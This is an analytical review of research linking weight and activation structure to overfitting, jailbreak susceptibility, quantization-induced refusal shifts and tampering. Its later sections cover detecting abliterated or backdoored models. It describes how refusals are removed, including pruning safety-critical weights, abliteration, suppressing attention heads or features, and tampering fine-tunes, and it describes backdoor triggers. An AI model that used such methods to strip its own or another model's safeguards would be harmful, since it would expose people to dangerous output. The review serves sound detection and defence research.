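For a 200 by 200 matrix this is about 28 standard deviations, and for the digit network's first layer, which has 784 inputs and 200 outputs, it is about 42. Smaller entries can sometimes produce a trap too. All the weights in that first layer started between −0.29 and 0.29, but in the late phase one had reached −14.78. That is about 90 times their initial standard deviation, so this weight could produce a trap on its own unless the typical weight had more than doubled in size by then.

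Prakash and Martin tested two simple explanations by editing the digit network and counting again. In each layer, they edited as many of the largest weights as there were traps. One edit changed the weights by the same total amount as removing the traps would, and the other set them to zero.

| Change to the network | Traps in all layers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 38.2 |
| Subtract each layer's mean | 36.4 |
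| Edit the largest weights, same total change as trap removal | 37.6 |
| Set the same weights to zero | 22.8 |

The second row rules out a shift in the mean, which the earlier paper had described as an effect of traps and a sign of atypical weights. Prakash and Martin conclude from the last two rows that traps are more complex than a single large weight. That seems right, but the distribution of the weights could still explain the result. Zeroing a few dozen of the network's nearly 200,000 weights removed 40% of the traps, and the next largest weights could account for many of the others.

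The change in the distribution also went beyond a few extreme values. Prakash and Martin measured the fit by the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the first layer's shuffled eigenvalues and that of the fitted law. The gap was 1.2% in the memorising phase, 1.1% in the generalising phase and 13.5% in the late phase. Only the late-phase gap was larger than the gaps for all 1,000 random matrices of the same shape. When they removed the outliers and fitted the law again, a gap of 7.6% remained.

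A trap count depends only on the distribution of entries and the randomness of the shuffle, so no control could separate it from that distribution. It may still summarise the distribution better than simpler statistics do. Prakash and Martin report that the trap count tracked overfitting in both their language model and their modular-addition model, while the kurtosis of the weights tracked it only in the language model. Random-matrix theory also supplies a cut-off for traps, whereas no established value of kurtosis marks harmful overfitting. These are fair reasons to prefer the count, though they come from very few systems.

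### Removing traps from a network

Oversized weights may still cause overfitting. To test this, Prakash and Martin record where each entry goes during the shuffle. They remove or shrink the outlying direction in the shuffled matrix, then return every entry to its original place. The edit changes some of the largest weights and many smaller ones scattered through the layer.

Their first use of this edit is a score that requires no real data. They feed random inputs to the model and compare its output probabilities before the edit, p, with those after it, q. The comparison is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

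$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{m_c}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

where c runs over the possible outputs. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0.69 when they do not overlap at all. If removing a trap changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.10. The trap's score is the average over many random inputs.

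The rank correlations between the traps' scores and the change in test error after removing each trap were 0.85 for 33 traps in the digit network, 0.90 for 31 in the modular-addition model and 0.71 for 51 in the GPT-2-style model. For the digit network, scores from random noise also put 36 traps in much the same order as scores from real test images (rank correlation 0.83). Someone without access to the data could therefore use random inputs to find the most influential traps.

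Influence can be good or bad, but the score in the example above is 0.10 whether the model was right or wrong to favour the first answer. Prakash and Martin list the score as one way to tell harmful traps from benign ones, but they say in their limitations section that only a test with known answers can do this. All the correlations come from models known to have overfitted, so a high score might mean something else in one that had not.

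The more direct test continued the digit network's training for 3,000 more passes, starting from a checkpoint with 50.33% test accuracy.

| Treatment during training | Final test accuracy | Final training accuracy | Traps left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.75% | 99.2% | 37.8 |
| Largest weights edited | 58.92% | 98.0% | 10.6 |
| Traps removed | 64.46% | 100% | 2.2 |

This is intervention evidence, because changing the structure reduced the failure without lowering training accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, removing traps gained 13.7 points and editing the largest weights gained 8.2, so oversized weights probably account for much of the harm. The 5.5-point difference suggests that removing traps also changes something else. It might simply regularise the network more strongly, which a comparison with random edits of the same size would test. The network recovered only partly,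 since similar networks averaged 89% in their generalising phase.

### When a spike helps and when it harms

Prakash and Martin connect traps to overfitting through a formula for a much simpler model, linear regression with more features than examples. Let c be the number of features divided by the number of examples. The data vary equally in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + γ times as large. This direction is the *spike*, and γ is its strength. The model fits its training answers exactly, using the smallest weights that can. In large problems, its error on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, approaches

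$$R = \alpha^2\tau^2\,\frac{c-1}{c}\left(b_\perp^2 + f\rho^2\right) + \frac{\tau_\varepsilon^2}{c-1}, \qquad f = \frac{1+\gamma}{(1+\gamma/c)^2}$$

Here τ² is the variance of the data in an ordinary direction, and τ_ε² is the variance of the noise in the answers. The true rule has an overall scale α, a part ρ that lies along the spike and a part b⊥ that does not. The spike's strength appears only in f, which multiplies ρ².

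| Spike strength γ, with c = 10 | Factor f on the aligned part |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 2.8 |
| 80 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

A moderate spike therefore increases the error, but a very strong one nearly eliminates the aligned part of the error. When c is 10, the error is largest at a spike strength of 8. If the true rule has no component along the spike (ρ = 0), the spike doesn't affect the error at any strength.

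A test that detects spikes would find both harmful and helpful ones. By Prakash and Martin's criterion, a spike separates from the random bulk once its strength exceeds the square root of c, about 3.2 in this example. In *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, Li and Sonthalia (2025) derived the more general formula and use a stricter criterion, (1 + √c)², which gives 17.3. Under either criterion, both a harmful spike of strength 50 and a helpful spike of strength 1,000 are visible.

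R measures absolute error, so a spike called "harmful" can still reduce the error relative to the variation being predicted. At strength 8, the aligned part of the answers varies nine times as much as it would without the spike, while its error is only 2.8 times as large. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that their result concerns absolute error and that the quantity being predicted may grow too.

Also, the formula describes spikes in the *data*, whereas a trap is an outlier in a scrambled weight matrix. No theorem converts one into the other, so the formula cannot estimate how much harm a given trap does. It does support Prakash and Martin's advice to test each trap's effect before calling it harmful.

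### The scan of gpt-oss

Prakash and Martin ran the same count on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, plotted the number of traps in each layer and reported many. They did not remove any traps, compute their scores or compare them with errors on new data. They describe the result as screening evidence only and warn against using trap counts as general scores for quality, overfitting or safety. Their earlier paper went further and suggested that anomalies in these models may hurt performance unpredictably.

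The scan covered no other released models, so it cannot show whether gpt-oss has more traps than Llama or Qwen models of similar quality, or how common traps are in sound language models.

The small experiments also differ greatly from OpenAI's training of these models. The digit network saw the same 1,000 images about two million times, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training on trillions of tokens of text. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 90.0% on MMLU and 80.1% on GPQA's science questions, so it has not suffered a general collapse like the digit network's. It could still have memorised parts of its training data, possibly including public test questions.

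### Could 4-bit weights or expert layers produce traps?

Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, with 32 experts per layer in the smaller model and 128 in the larger. The feed-forward blocks, which contain the experts, hold 114.7 billion of the larger model's 116.8 billion weights. In the last stage of training, OpenAI quantized the expert weights to a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Prakash and Martin do not say which matrices they scanned or how they handled the 4-bit weights.

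MXFP4 stores each weight as one of 16 codes and gives each group of 32 weights a shared scale, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight. If a program treated the packed codes as ordinary numbers, the spectrum would be meaningless. Rounding is unlikely to create a large trap in properly decoded weights, because it changes a large weight by no more than about a quarter of its value. The models' hidden states have 2,880 coordinates, and in a square matrix of that width the guarantee above requires an entry of about 107 standard deviations. A weight that extreme would have been extreme before rounding too. Rounding could still move an eigenvalue near the cut-off across it.

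Each token goes to only four experts per layer, so some experts may receive far more training than others and end up with larger weights. If a program pooled the weights of 32 experts, and one expert's weights were ten times as large as the others', a typical weight from that expert would be only about five standard deviations from zero in the pooled set. Even that difference would probably not produce a distant outlier, though it could affect eigenvalues close to the edge.

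Scanning the experts separately would avoid the pooling but could inflate the count. A layer with 128 experts and one trap in each would have 128 traps, while the modular-addition transformer had only eight matrices. Any comparison with the small models would therefore need to use the number of traps per matrix. An eigenvalue just beyond the cut-off also counts the same as one far outside it, so the positions of the outliers matter as well.

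A researcher could easily check some of this by looking for traps in the attention matrices. Those matrices are not in the 4-bit format and contain no experts, so any traps there would need another explanation. The researcher could also convert an ordinary 16-bit model to MXFP4 and count its traps before and after the conversion.

If the traps come from large weights, they might be harmless or even necessary. The experiments on super weights found both harmless and necessary large weights in working language models. Removing a trap from gpt-oss could therefore damage the model instead of improving it.

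### Who has tested the method

All the published work on correlation traps seems to come from Martin and co-authors. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) first reported the late decline and the traps that accompany it, and the two 2026 papers extend that study. Martin runs a consulting firm and develops the program that defines and counts the traps, so replication by others would be more valuable.

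The latest follow-up, Martin's *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026), repeats the result for the digit network and distinguishes traps more clearly from heavy tails. A trap can distort the fitted tail exponent, but a smooth spectrum can have a very heavy tail without any trap. Martin also shows tail exponents for the layers of both gpt-oss models and for the changes that instruction training made to Qwen2.5 models, with warning ranges that he calls heuristic. These exponents are a separate measure and do not show what the traps do.

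The experiment that Prakash and Martin ran on small models is still missing for gpt-oss. A researcher could remove the highest-scoring traps from gpt-oss-20b one at a time and measure the model's accuracy on newly written questions, with equally large edits to other weights as a control. OpenAI says gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, so a group outside the large companies could do this.

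## Weight structure and susceptibility to jailbreaks

Susceptibility to jailbreaks is easier to miss than overfitting, which a test on new data reveals. A model can refuse every plainly worded harmful request and still comply with a reworded one, so a warning sign in the weights would be especially valuable.

The hypothesis is that some measurable structure in the weights predicts which safety-trained models will yield to jailbreaks, including models that weren't used to develop the measure. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that a small share of each model's weights carries its safety behaviour. There is good evidence for the weaker claim, but it could be true of every model, and so might not help distinguish robust models from fragile ones.

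### Where safety behaviour sits

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, made an early case for the weaker claim using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama2-chat. They found that about 3% of the weights, or roughly 200 million in the smaller model, matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. A similar search over directions in each matrix found about 2.5%. Removing these parts raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90%, with little loss on six tests of language and reasoning. They counted any reply without the usual refusal phrases as a success, so some of these replies may have been useless to an attacker.

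They also suggested that this sparsity could measure how brittle a model's safeguards are, an early form of the strong hypothesis. Two sizes of one model are too few to test it, and one of their results counts against it. When they froze the safety-critical weights, the model's safeguards withstood only minor fine-tuning. Heavier fine-tuning may have created new pathways that bypass the frozen weights, so a model's weakness need not lie in the weights that produce its refusals.

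Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights behind harmful output in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Like Datta and colleagues, they scored each weight by multiplying its value by its gradient, here on harmful replies, and they excluded any weight that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Zeroing the top-scoring weights that remained, between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total (about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the 8B model), sharply reduced harmful output under a range of jailbreaks.

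The models' scores in knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed largely intact after the weights were removed. Broader damage was a concern because Datta and colleagues ruined Llama-3.2-3B by zeroing about 1,500 weights. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar magnitude, did not have the same effect on harmful output, and the method could not remove factual knowledge as cleanly. Removing weights found from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful output share some weights.

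The pruned models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful output. Orgad and colleagues describe the pruned weights as necessary but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only these weights collapses.

Their comparison of different models comes closer to the strong hypothesis. Harmful output was easier to separate from other abilities in safety-trained models than in the pretrained models they came from, and it was easier still in models that refused more. But refusing plain requests does not show that a model resists jailbreaks, and before pruning, these safety-trained models still gave harmful replies when jailbroken. The measurement is also not static, since it requires harmful replies from a jailbroken copy and repeated rounds of pruning and testing.

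It is unclear whether a higher concentration of safety-related weights suggests that a model is more or less vulnerable to jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues treat concentrated refusal weights as a sign of brittleness, while Orgad and colleagues found that safety training concentrates the weights for harmful output. Both can be right, because they describe different weights. But an inspector who found a compact safety-related structure would not know from that alone whether to worry.

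### Comparing geometry with robustness

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the strong hypothesis directly in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They mainly studied model merging, which adds the weight changes of a specialist model, such as one trained in mathematics, to a safety-trained model. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded as fixed prompts and under attacks that try several wordings or adapt to the model.

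A model's compliance rate can differ greatly between fixed prompts and jailbreak templates. Gemma-2-9B complied with only 2% of the fixed prompts, the lowest rate of the six models tested, but with 64% when Ma and colleagues used a set of public jailbreak templates. For Phi-4-mini, the rates were 12% and 16%. A weight measure that tracks ordinary refusals could therefore be a poor predictor of susceptibility to jailbreaks.

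Ma and colleagues described the geometry using a reference comparison with an unsafe model as the reference. They subtracted from each model the weights of an abliterated copy, which had been edited to stop refusing. They then computed how concentrated the difference is, for instance by dividing its largest singular value by the second largest. A higher ratio means that a single direction accounts for more of the difference.

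| Model | Ratio of the two largest singular values | Behaviour under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 95.9 | Robust |
| One of the two Qwen2.5 models (7B and 14B) | 89.6 | Fragile |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | Robust |
| Mistral-7B | 76.2 | Unsafe even without an attack |
| The other Qwen2.5 model | 68.6 | Fragile |

Susceptibility to jailbreaks does not consistently rise or fall with weight concentration. Phi-4-mini has the highest concentration ratio and is robust, while the two fragile Qwen models have the lowest and second-highest ratios. No cut-off separates the fragile models from the robust ones, and the other measures of concentration rank the models in the same order. Ma and colleagues also tried to predict how much a merge would weaken a model against attacks from the geometry of the weight changes. When they held out one base model at a time, their predictions were no better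 than chance.

Results from five models can refute a strict rule but can't rule out a moderate correlation. They also could not have confirmed the hypothesis, because with two fragile and two robust models, a measure unrelated to robustness would separate the pairs perfectly one time in three.

The measure itself may also be poor. In all five models the difference was almost entirely one-dimensional, with an effective rank between 1.01 and 1.02, where 1 means a single direction. The editing method probably explains this, because removing one direction from a matrix changes it by a matrix of rank one, whatever the model. The second singular value may then come mostly from rounding in the edited copy, in which case the ratio would be a poor measure of the original's safety training. Ma and colleagues excluded Gemma because the maker of its abliterated copy used a different editing method, so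 they too regard the numbers as dependent on the method.

Whether a model counts as robust also depends on the attack. The templates succeeded far less often against Phi-4-mini than against Qwen2.5-14B (16% versus 54%), but an automated search for harmful prompts succeeded more often against Phi-4-mini (28% versus 20%). Ma and colleagues consider the search unreliable for comparing model families because they gave it a small fixed budget. Anyone looking for a weight measure of susceptibility would first have to decide which attacks to include.

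Tests on more models show that susceptibility can be predicted from behaviour. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used the replies of 79 models and no weights. They repeatedly fitted their method on 50 models and tested it on the other 29. With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, it identified the most susceptible quarter with an average precision of 0.94, where guessing would give about 0.25. Most of the predictive power came from counting how many of the 50 prompts succeeded, so a weight measure would have to compete with a test that takes very little effort.

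### Heads and features that respond to particular prompts

A successful jailbreak changes the prompt but not the weights. Several 2026 studies trace jailbreaks' success to a few parts of the model, but they found those parts by running the model on particular prompts.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compared plain harmful requests that Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B refused with jailbreak versions that the models complied with. In each model, about 20 attention heads contributed to refusal on the plain request but much less on the jailbreak. Suppressing eight of these heads made Llama-3-8B comply with 95% of plain requests and Llama-2-7B with 82%. Suppressing about 20 random heads produced compliance rates of only 4% and 10%. Other heads kept responding to the harmful content even when the jailbreak succeeded.

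Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B had nearly the same number of vulnerable heads, 21 and 20 respectively. Yet from about 10,000 attack attempts, Yin and colleagues obtained 176 usable successes against Llama-3-8B and 378 against Llama-2-7B. The number of vulnerable heads would not have distinguished these two models, though two models are too few to show whether it would distinguish others.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, used a separately trained network to break each feed-forward block's computation into thousands of *features*, each of which responds to a certain kind of content. About 99% of these features are inactive on any given prompt, some because the prompt lacks the content they respond to and others because active features suppress them. In five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, switching off a single safety-related feature turned up to 82.5%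 of refusals into compliance.

Successful jailbreaks often had a similar effect. In three instruction-tuned models, the features that Swain and Dutta ranked highest were suppressed roughly two to four times as strongly as on the refused request, and their activation fell by up to 80%. When the researchers strengthened the suppression directly, without changing the prompt, 29% of refusals flipped, compared with 5% when they amplified random features. Restoring one suppressed feature rarely brought the refusal back, so refusal seems to depend on several features together.

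One comparison by Swain and Dutta is weak evidence for the strong hypothesis. Switching off the most critical feature flipped 54% of refusals in Qwen3-8B and 81% in Gemma-2-2B, and jailbreak prompts succeeded slightly less often on Qwen3-8B (23.4%) than on Gemma-2-2B (27.1%). Swain and Dutta suggest that better-aligned models spread refusal over more features. However, the models also differ in size and developer, and Gemma-2-2B is a base model without instruction training, so the gap could have many other causes.

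*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that the same attack's success rate varies with context unrelated to safety. Even a perfect static measure would give only one number per model, so it could at best predict an average over such contexts.

### Refusals before and after quantization

Outliers might affect safety through quantization, because they make the rounding coarser, which could weaken refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies in two settings. In one, the model continued a reply that began compliantly. In the other, it wrote its own replies to jailbreak prompts. The table shows how much 4-bit rounding changed the share of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

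| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. The automatic judge missed many harmful replies, and by Kaya's own labels the Qwen2.5-3B increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. The 4-bit Llama model also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks, so it had not simply become safer.

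*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) also found that refusals of harmless requests increased in some models and decreased in others. The average refusal rate barely changed, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from the same family.

Kaya's controls test whether the size of the rounding errors can explain the shifts. In the format tested, each group of 64 neighbouring weights shares a step size. If outliers weakened refusals only by making errors larger, any errors of the same size should have a similar effect. Kaya made three copies of each model with the real errors shuffled within their groups, and three with random noise of matching size. Across the six copies, the average change was +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B,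 both too close to zero to count as shifts.

Scaling the real errors changed behaviour almost in proportion. At half their size, the errors made Llama-3.2-3B comply 5.8 points less often while barely worsening its predictions of ordinary text. Reversing the sign of every error also reversed the sign of the estimated shifts. The shifts therefore depend mainly on which errors fall on which weights, which a measure of how extreme the outliers are does not capture.

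Outliers might still account for part of the shift in Llama-3.2-3B, because large weights help determine how error sizes vary between groups. The model's three shuffled copies, which keep each group's error sizes, complied 4.8 points less often on average, while the three noise copies, which do not keep them, complied 2.5 points more often. Three copies of each kind are too few to tell whether outliers contributed.

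The results for other 4-bit methods are no clearer. AWQ, which protects the weights that multiply large activations, removed the shift in Llama-3.2-3B but not in Qwen2.5-3B. The Llama result is consistent with activation outliers contributing to the shift in that model, but AWQ also changes rounding errors throughout the network, which might have removed the shift by chance. Q4_K_M, a popular format, shifted neither model.

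Nobody seems to have directly tested whether outliers cause the shift in refusals after rounding. A test could spread them out before rounding with several random rotations, like those in *QuaRot*, and measure refusals for each one. If outliers cause the shift, it should shrink under nearly every rotation.

Refusals can also change while the weights stay the same, and a scan of the weights would not detect this. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on harmful requests after rounding only the attention keys and values that a model stores as it writes. At 4 bits, the refusal rate changed by less than 5 percentage points in six models. At 3 bits, it fell from 51.9% to 32.8% in DeepSeek-7B but rose from 65.3% to 76.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. At 2 bits, it fell in all six, though a model damaged that badly may give neither refusals nor useful help.

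### A weakness that all 21 models share

Anyone who downloads a model can change its weights as well as its prompts. In *TamperBench*, a project led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested how well safeguards survive such changes. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. For each model, they recorded the most harmful result among those that lowered its score on the MMLU-Pro exam by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on the model's willingness to help and how specific and convincing its help was.

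Every model scored above 0.74. The worst scores for models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence were all between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, so greater size did not protect them.

These results hardly vary between models, so a screening test that flagged every model would be right each time without helping anyone choose between them. Jailbreak prompts, however, succeed far more often on some models than on others, so a good measure would have differences to predict.

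The small remaining differences do not follow a consistent pattern. Post-training made Qwen3 models slightly harder to tamper with and Llama 3 models slightly easier. One defended version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model, but its MMLU-Pro score had dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. A scan that singled out this model might be detecting the damage to its abilities.

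The 21 models also amount to fewer than 21 independent cases. Five are defended versions of the same Llama model, and others are base models that had not gone through post-training, although the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* presents them as 21 of the most popular open-weight models. Still, none of them withstood tampering, and Hossain and colleagues obtained much the same result when they themselves applied seven published defences to three models.

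## Detecting altered models by comparing them with a reference

Tampering made all 21 models in the TamperBench project help with harmful requests, so anyone who downloads a copy of an open model may want to check whether someone has altered it. If they also have the original, they can subtract its weights from the copy's and examine only what changed.

### What subtraction isolates

A model's weights reflect everything it learned, mostly from ordinary text, along with traces of their random starting values. Fine-tuning or editing adds a comparatively small change. Subtracting the earlier version's weights leaves only that change.

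The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. If an edit changes the rows to (2.03, 1.06) and (1.01, 2.02), the singular values become about 3.06 and 0.99, which would not look unusual. But the difference between the two matrices has rows (0.03, 0.06) and (0.01, 0.02). Both rows are multiples of (1, 2), which means the difference has *rank one*, so the edit can move the layer's output in only one direction.

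The *energy* of the difference ΔW is the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the sum of its squared entries. The share that belongs to the largest singular value is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

| Rows of the difference | Squared singular values | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.03, 0.06), (0.01, 0.02) | 0.0050 and 0 | 100% |
| (0.03, 0.06), (0.02, 0.02) | 0.0052 and 0.0001 | 99% |
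| (0.05, 0.01), (−0.01, 0.05) | 0.0026 and 0.0026 | 50% |

The second row adds a small unrelated change to the edit, and the third row shows a change with no preferred direction. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a change spread evenly over all directions would have a share of 0.02%, so a share near 100% stands out.

Abliteration replaces a weight matrix W with W − r(rᵀW), where r is a refusal direction of length 1, so that the matrix's output has no component along r. This changes W by a rank-one matrix. Fine-tuning on a single input v also makes a rank-one change, as Zhong and Raghunathan argue, because each gradient descent update is some vector times vᵀ, and so is the sum of the updates. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, but a trigger phrase repeated in hundreds of examples may still produce a change concentrated in a few directions.

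### Watching the directions that fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan use such traces to monitor a model while people use it. For each layer, they take the top 20 singular directions of the change in the attention-output matrix and the top 20 of the change in the down-projection matrix. They run ordinary chats through the model and record the range of cosine similarities between each direction and the tokens' hidden states. They then flag any later input with a token whose similarity to one of the directions falls outside that direction's range.

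If n − 1 normal inputs have set the range for one direction, the next normal input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. Either would be a false alarm. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. The measured rates on ordinary chats were lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%, presumably because one odd input tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

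The test models had a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a secret trigger appears. They refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained the trigger. Some had been trained with *LoRA*, a method that saves compute by learning a low-rank addition to the weights. The table shows the share of triggered uses that the monitor had flagged by the end of the reply.

| Trigger | LoRA | All weights trained | Poisoned human feedback |
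| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One trigger | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Two triggers, needed together | 100% | 100% | |
| Several different triggers | 66.7% | 93.3% | |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.7% to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary chats and so had widened the normal ranges. With rarer trigger words, the share of prompts the monitor flagged before the reply began rose from 27% to 53%, but the final figure rose only to 69.7%, so common words explain only part of the weakness.

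They repeated the test on five models trained on poisoned human feedback, using the singular directions of the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights.

| Model | Base subtracted | Not subtracted, prompt only | Not subtracted, after reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% | 43.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

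The false positive rate was below 2% with subtraction and about 10% without it, so the prompt-only results for models 1 and 4 are no better than random flagging. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise from the random starting weights hides the signal.

A reference helps only if the comparison separates the different changes made by training. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried measuring the total distance between the hidden states of the base and fine-tuned models. This method flagged between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, but also between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts without a trigger. The same training had taught the models to refuse such prompts, which also moved their hidden states.

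Some intervention evidence suggests that the directions carry learned behaviour. In Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to lose hazardous knowledge, removing the flagged directions from the hidden states recovered 77% of the original performance on a biology test and 39% on a cybersecurity test.

But the monitor flags individual inputs, so before release it can find a backdoor only if one of the inspector's test texts happens to contain the trigger. It is better at revealing what fine-tuning emphasised. For example, 26 of the directions in Qwen 2.5 7B involved emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. On prompts suited to emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The lack of a direction for a topic is only weak evidence that fine-tuning left it out, though. Politics made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of its directions were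 about politics.

### An audit for removed refusals

To judge whether someone has removed a model's refusals, Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combines a measure of activations with a measure of weights. For the first, Hurtado runs the reference model on 500 harmful prompts and 500 matched harmless ones. In each middle layer ℓ, the difference between the two average hidden states at the last token, scaled to length 1, gives a refusal direction r. The *gap* of a model M is how far apart its own averages lie along that direction, averaged over the set B of middle layers:

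$$\text{gap}(M) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\ell\in B}\left(\mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}}\right)\cdot r_\ell, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{gap}(\text{candidate})}{\text{gap}(\text{reference})}$$

The ratio ρ is near 1 if the candidate still separates harmful from harmless prompts as the reference does, and near 0 if it no longer separates them.

The second measure, E₁, is the energy share from the matrix example. Hurtado computes it for the change in each attention-output and down-projection matrix in the same layers W, and takes the average:

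$$E_1 = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{m\in W}\frac{\sigma_1^2(\Delta W_m)}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2(\Delta W_m)}$$

The final score is z(−ρ) + z(E₁), where z is the number of standard deviations above the average of a comparison group. If the group averages 0.6 on both measures, with standard deviations of 0.4 for ρ and 0.3 for E₁, a candidate with ρ = 0.2 and E₁ = 0.9 scores 1 + 1 = 2.

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public models without working refusals and 37 with harmless changes, from the Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the last two columns, Hurtado set the threshold using all families but one and applied it to the family left out, repeating this for each family.

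| Measure | AUROC | Detection, held-out families | False positives, held-out families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Activation gap ρ | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| Weight share E₁ | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |

This is close to the standard of evidence a screening test needs, but the samples are small. The 95% intervals are 81% to 96% for detection and 3% to 22% for false positives. Whether an 11% false positive rate is tolerable also depends on how rare altered models are.

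Each measure works in some cases where the other fails. Some editing tools remove refusal along several directions at once, and ρ measures only one of them. In reasoning models, refusal may be determined during the written reasoning, after the point where Hurtado measures the gap. In both cases, the edit still leaves a concentrated change in the weights, which E₁ detects. But E₁ detects such changes whatever their purpose. When Hurtado removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction, E₁ was 1.0, but ρ stayed at 0.99 and the model still refused.

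The audit was never tested on the models for which it would be most useful, those that behave well in tests but badly elsewhere. An automatic judge labelled the 57 models by reading their replies to harmful prompts, and Hurtado excluded 14 models that still refused. An inspector could therefore have identified all 57 by giving them the same prompts. Computing ρ also requires running the model on harmful prompts, so the audit only avoids generating and judging replies.

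### Scanning activations without a reference

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tried to do without a reference. The scan finds the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the candidate itself, then computes

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

where the μ values are average positions along that direction and s is the typical spread within each group. Messenger treats a separation above 3.5 as a sign of intact safety training and one below 2 as a sign of none. The table compares it with the share of 20 harmful requests that each model complied with, counting partial compliance in part.

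| Model | Separation | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, official chat version | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, official chat version | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| DarkIdol, a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B | 5.45 | 97% |
| Dolphin 2.9, trained on data without refusals | 1.32 | 95% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, official | 1.39 | 95% |

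Across 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.55. Fisher's formula gives a confidence interval of about −0.83 to −0.02, so the relation could be strong or almost absent. Messenger set the thresholds on 13 models and classified the one left out, repeating this for each model, and got 10 of the 14 right. The measurement is also noisy because it uses 16 pairs of prompts. For 62% of the scores, the 3.5 threshold was within the margin of error.

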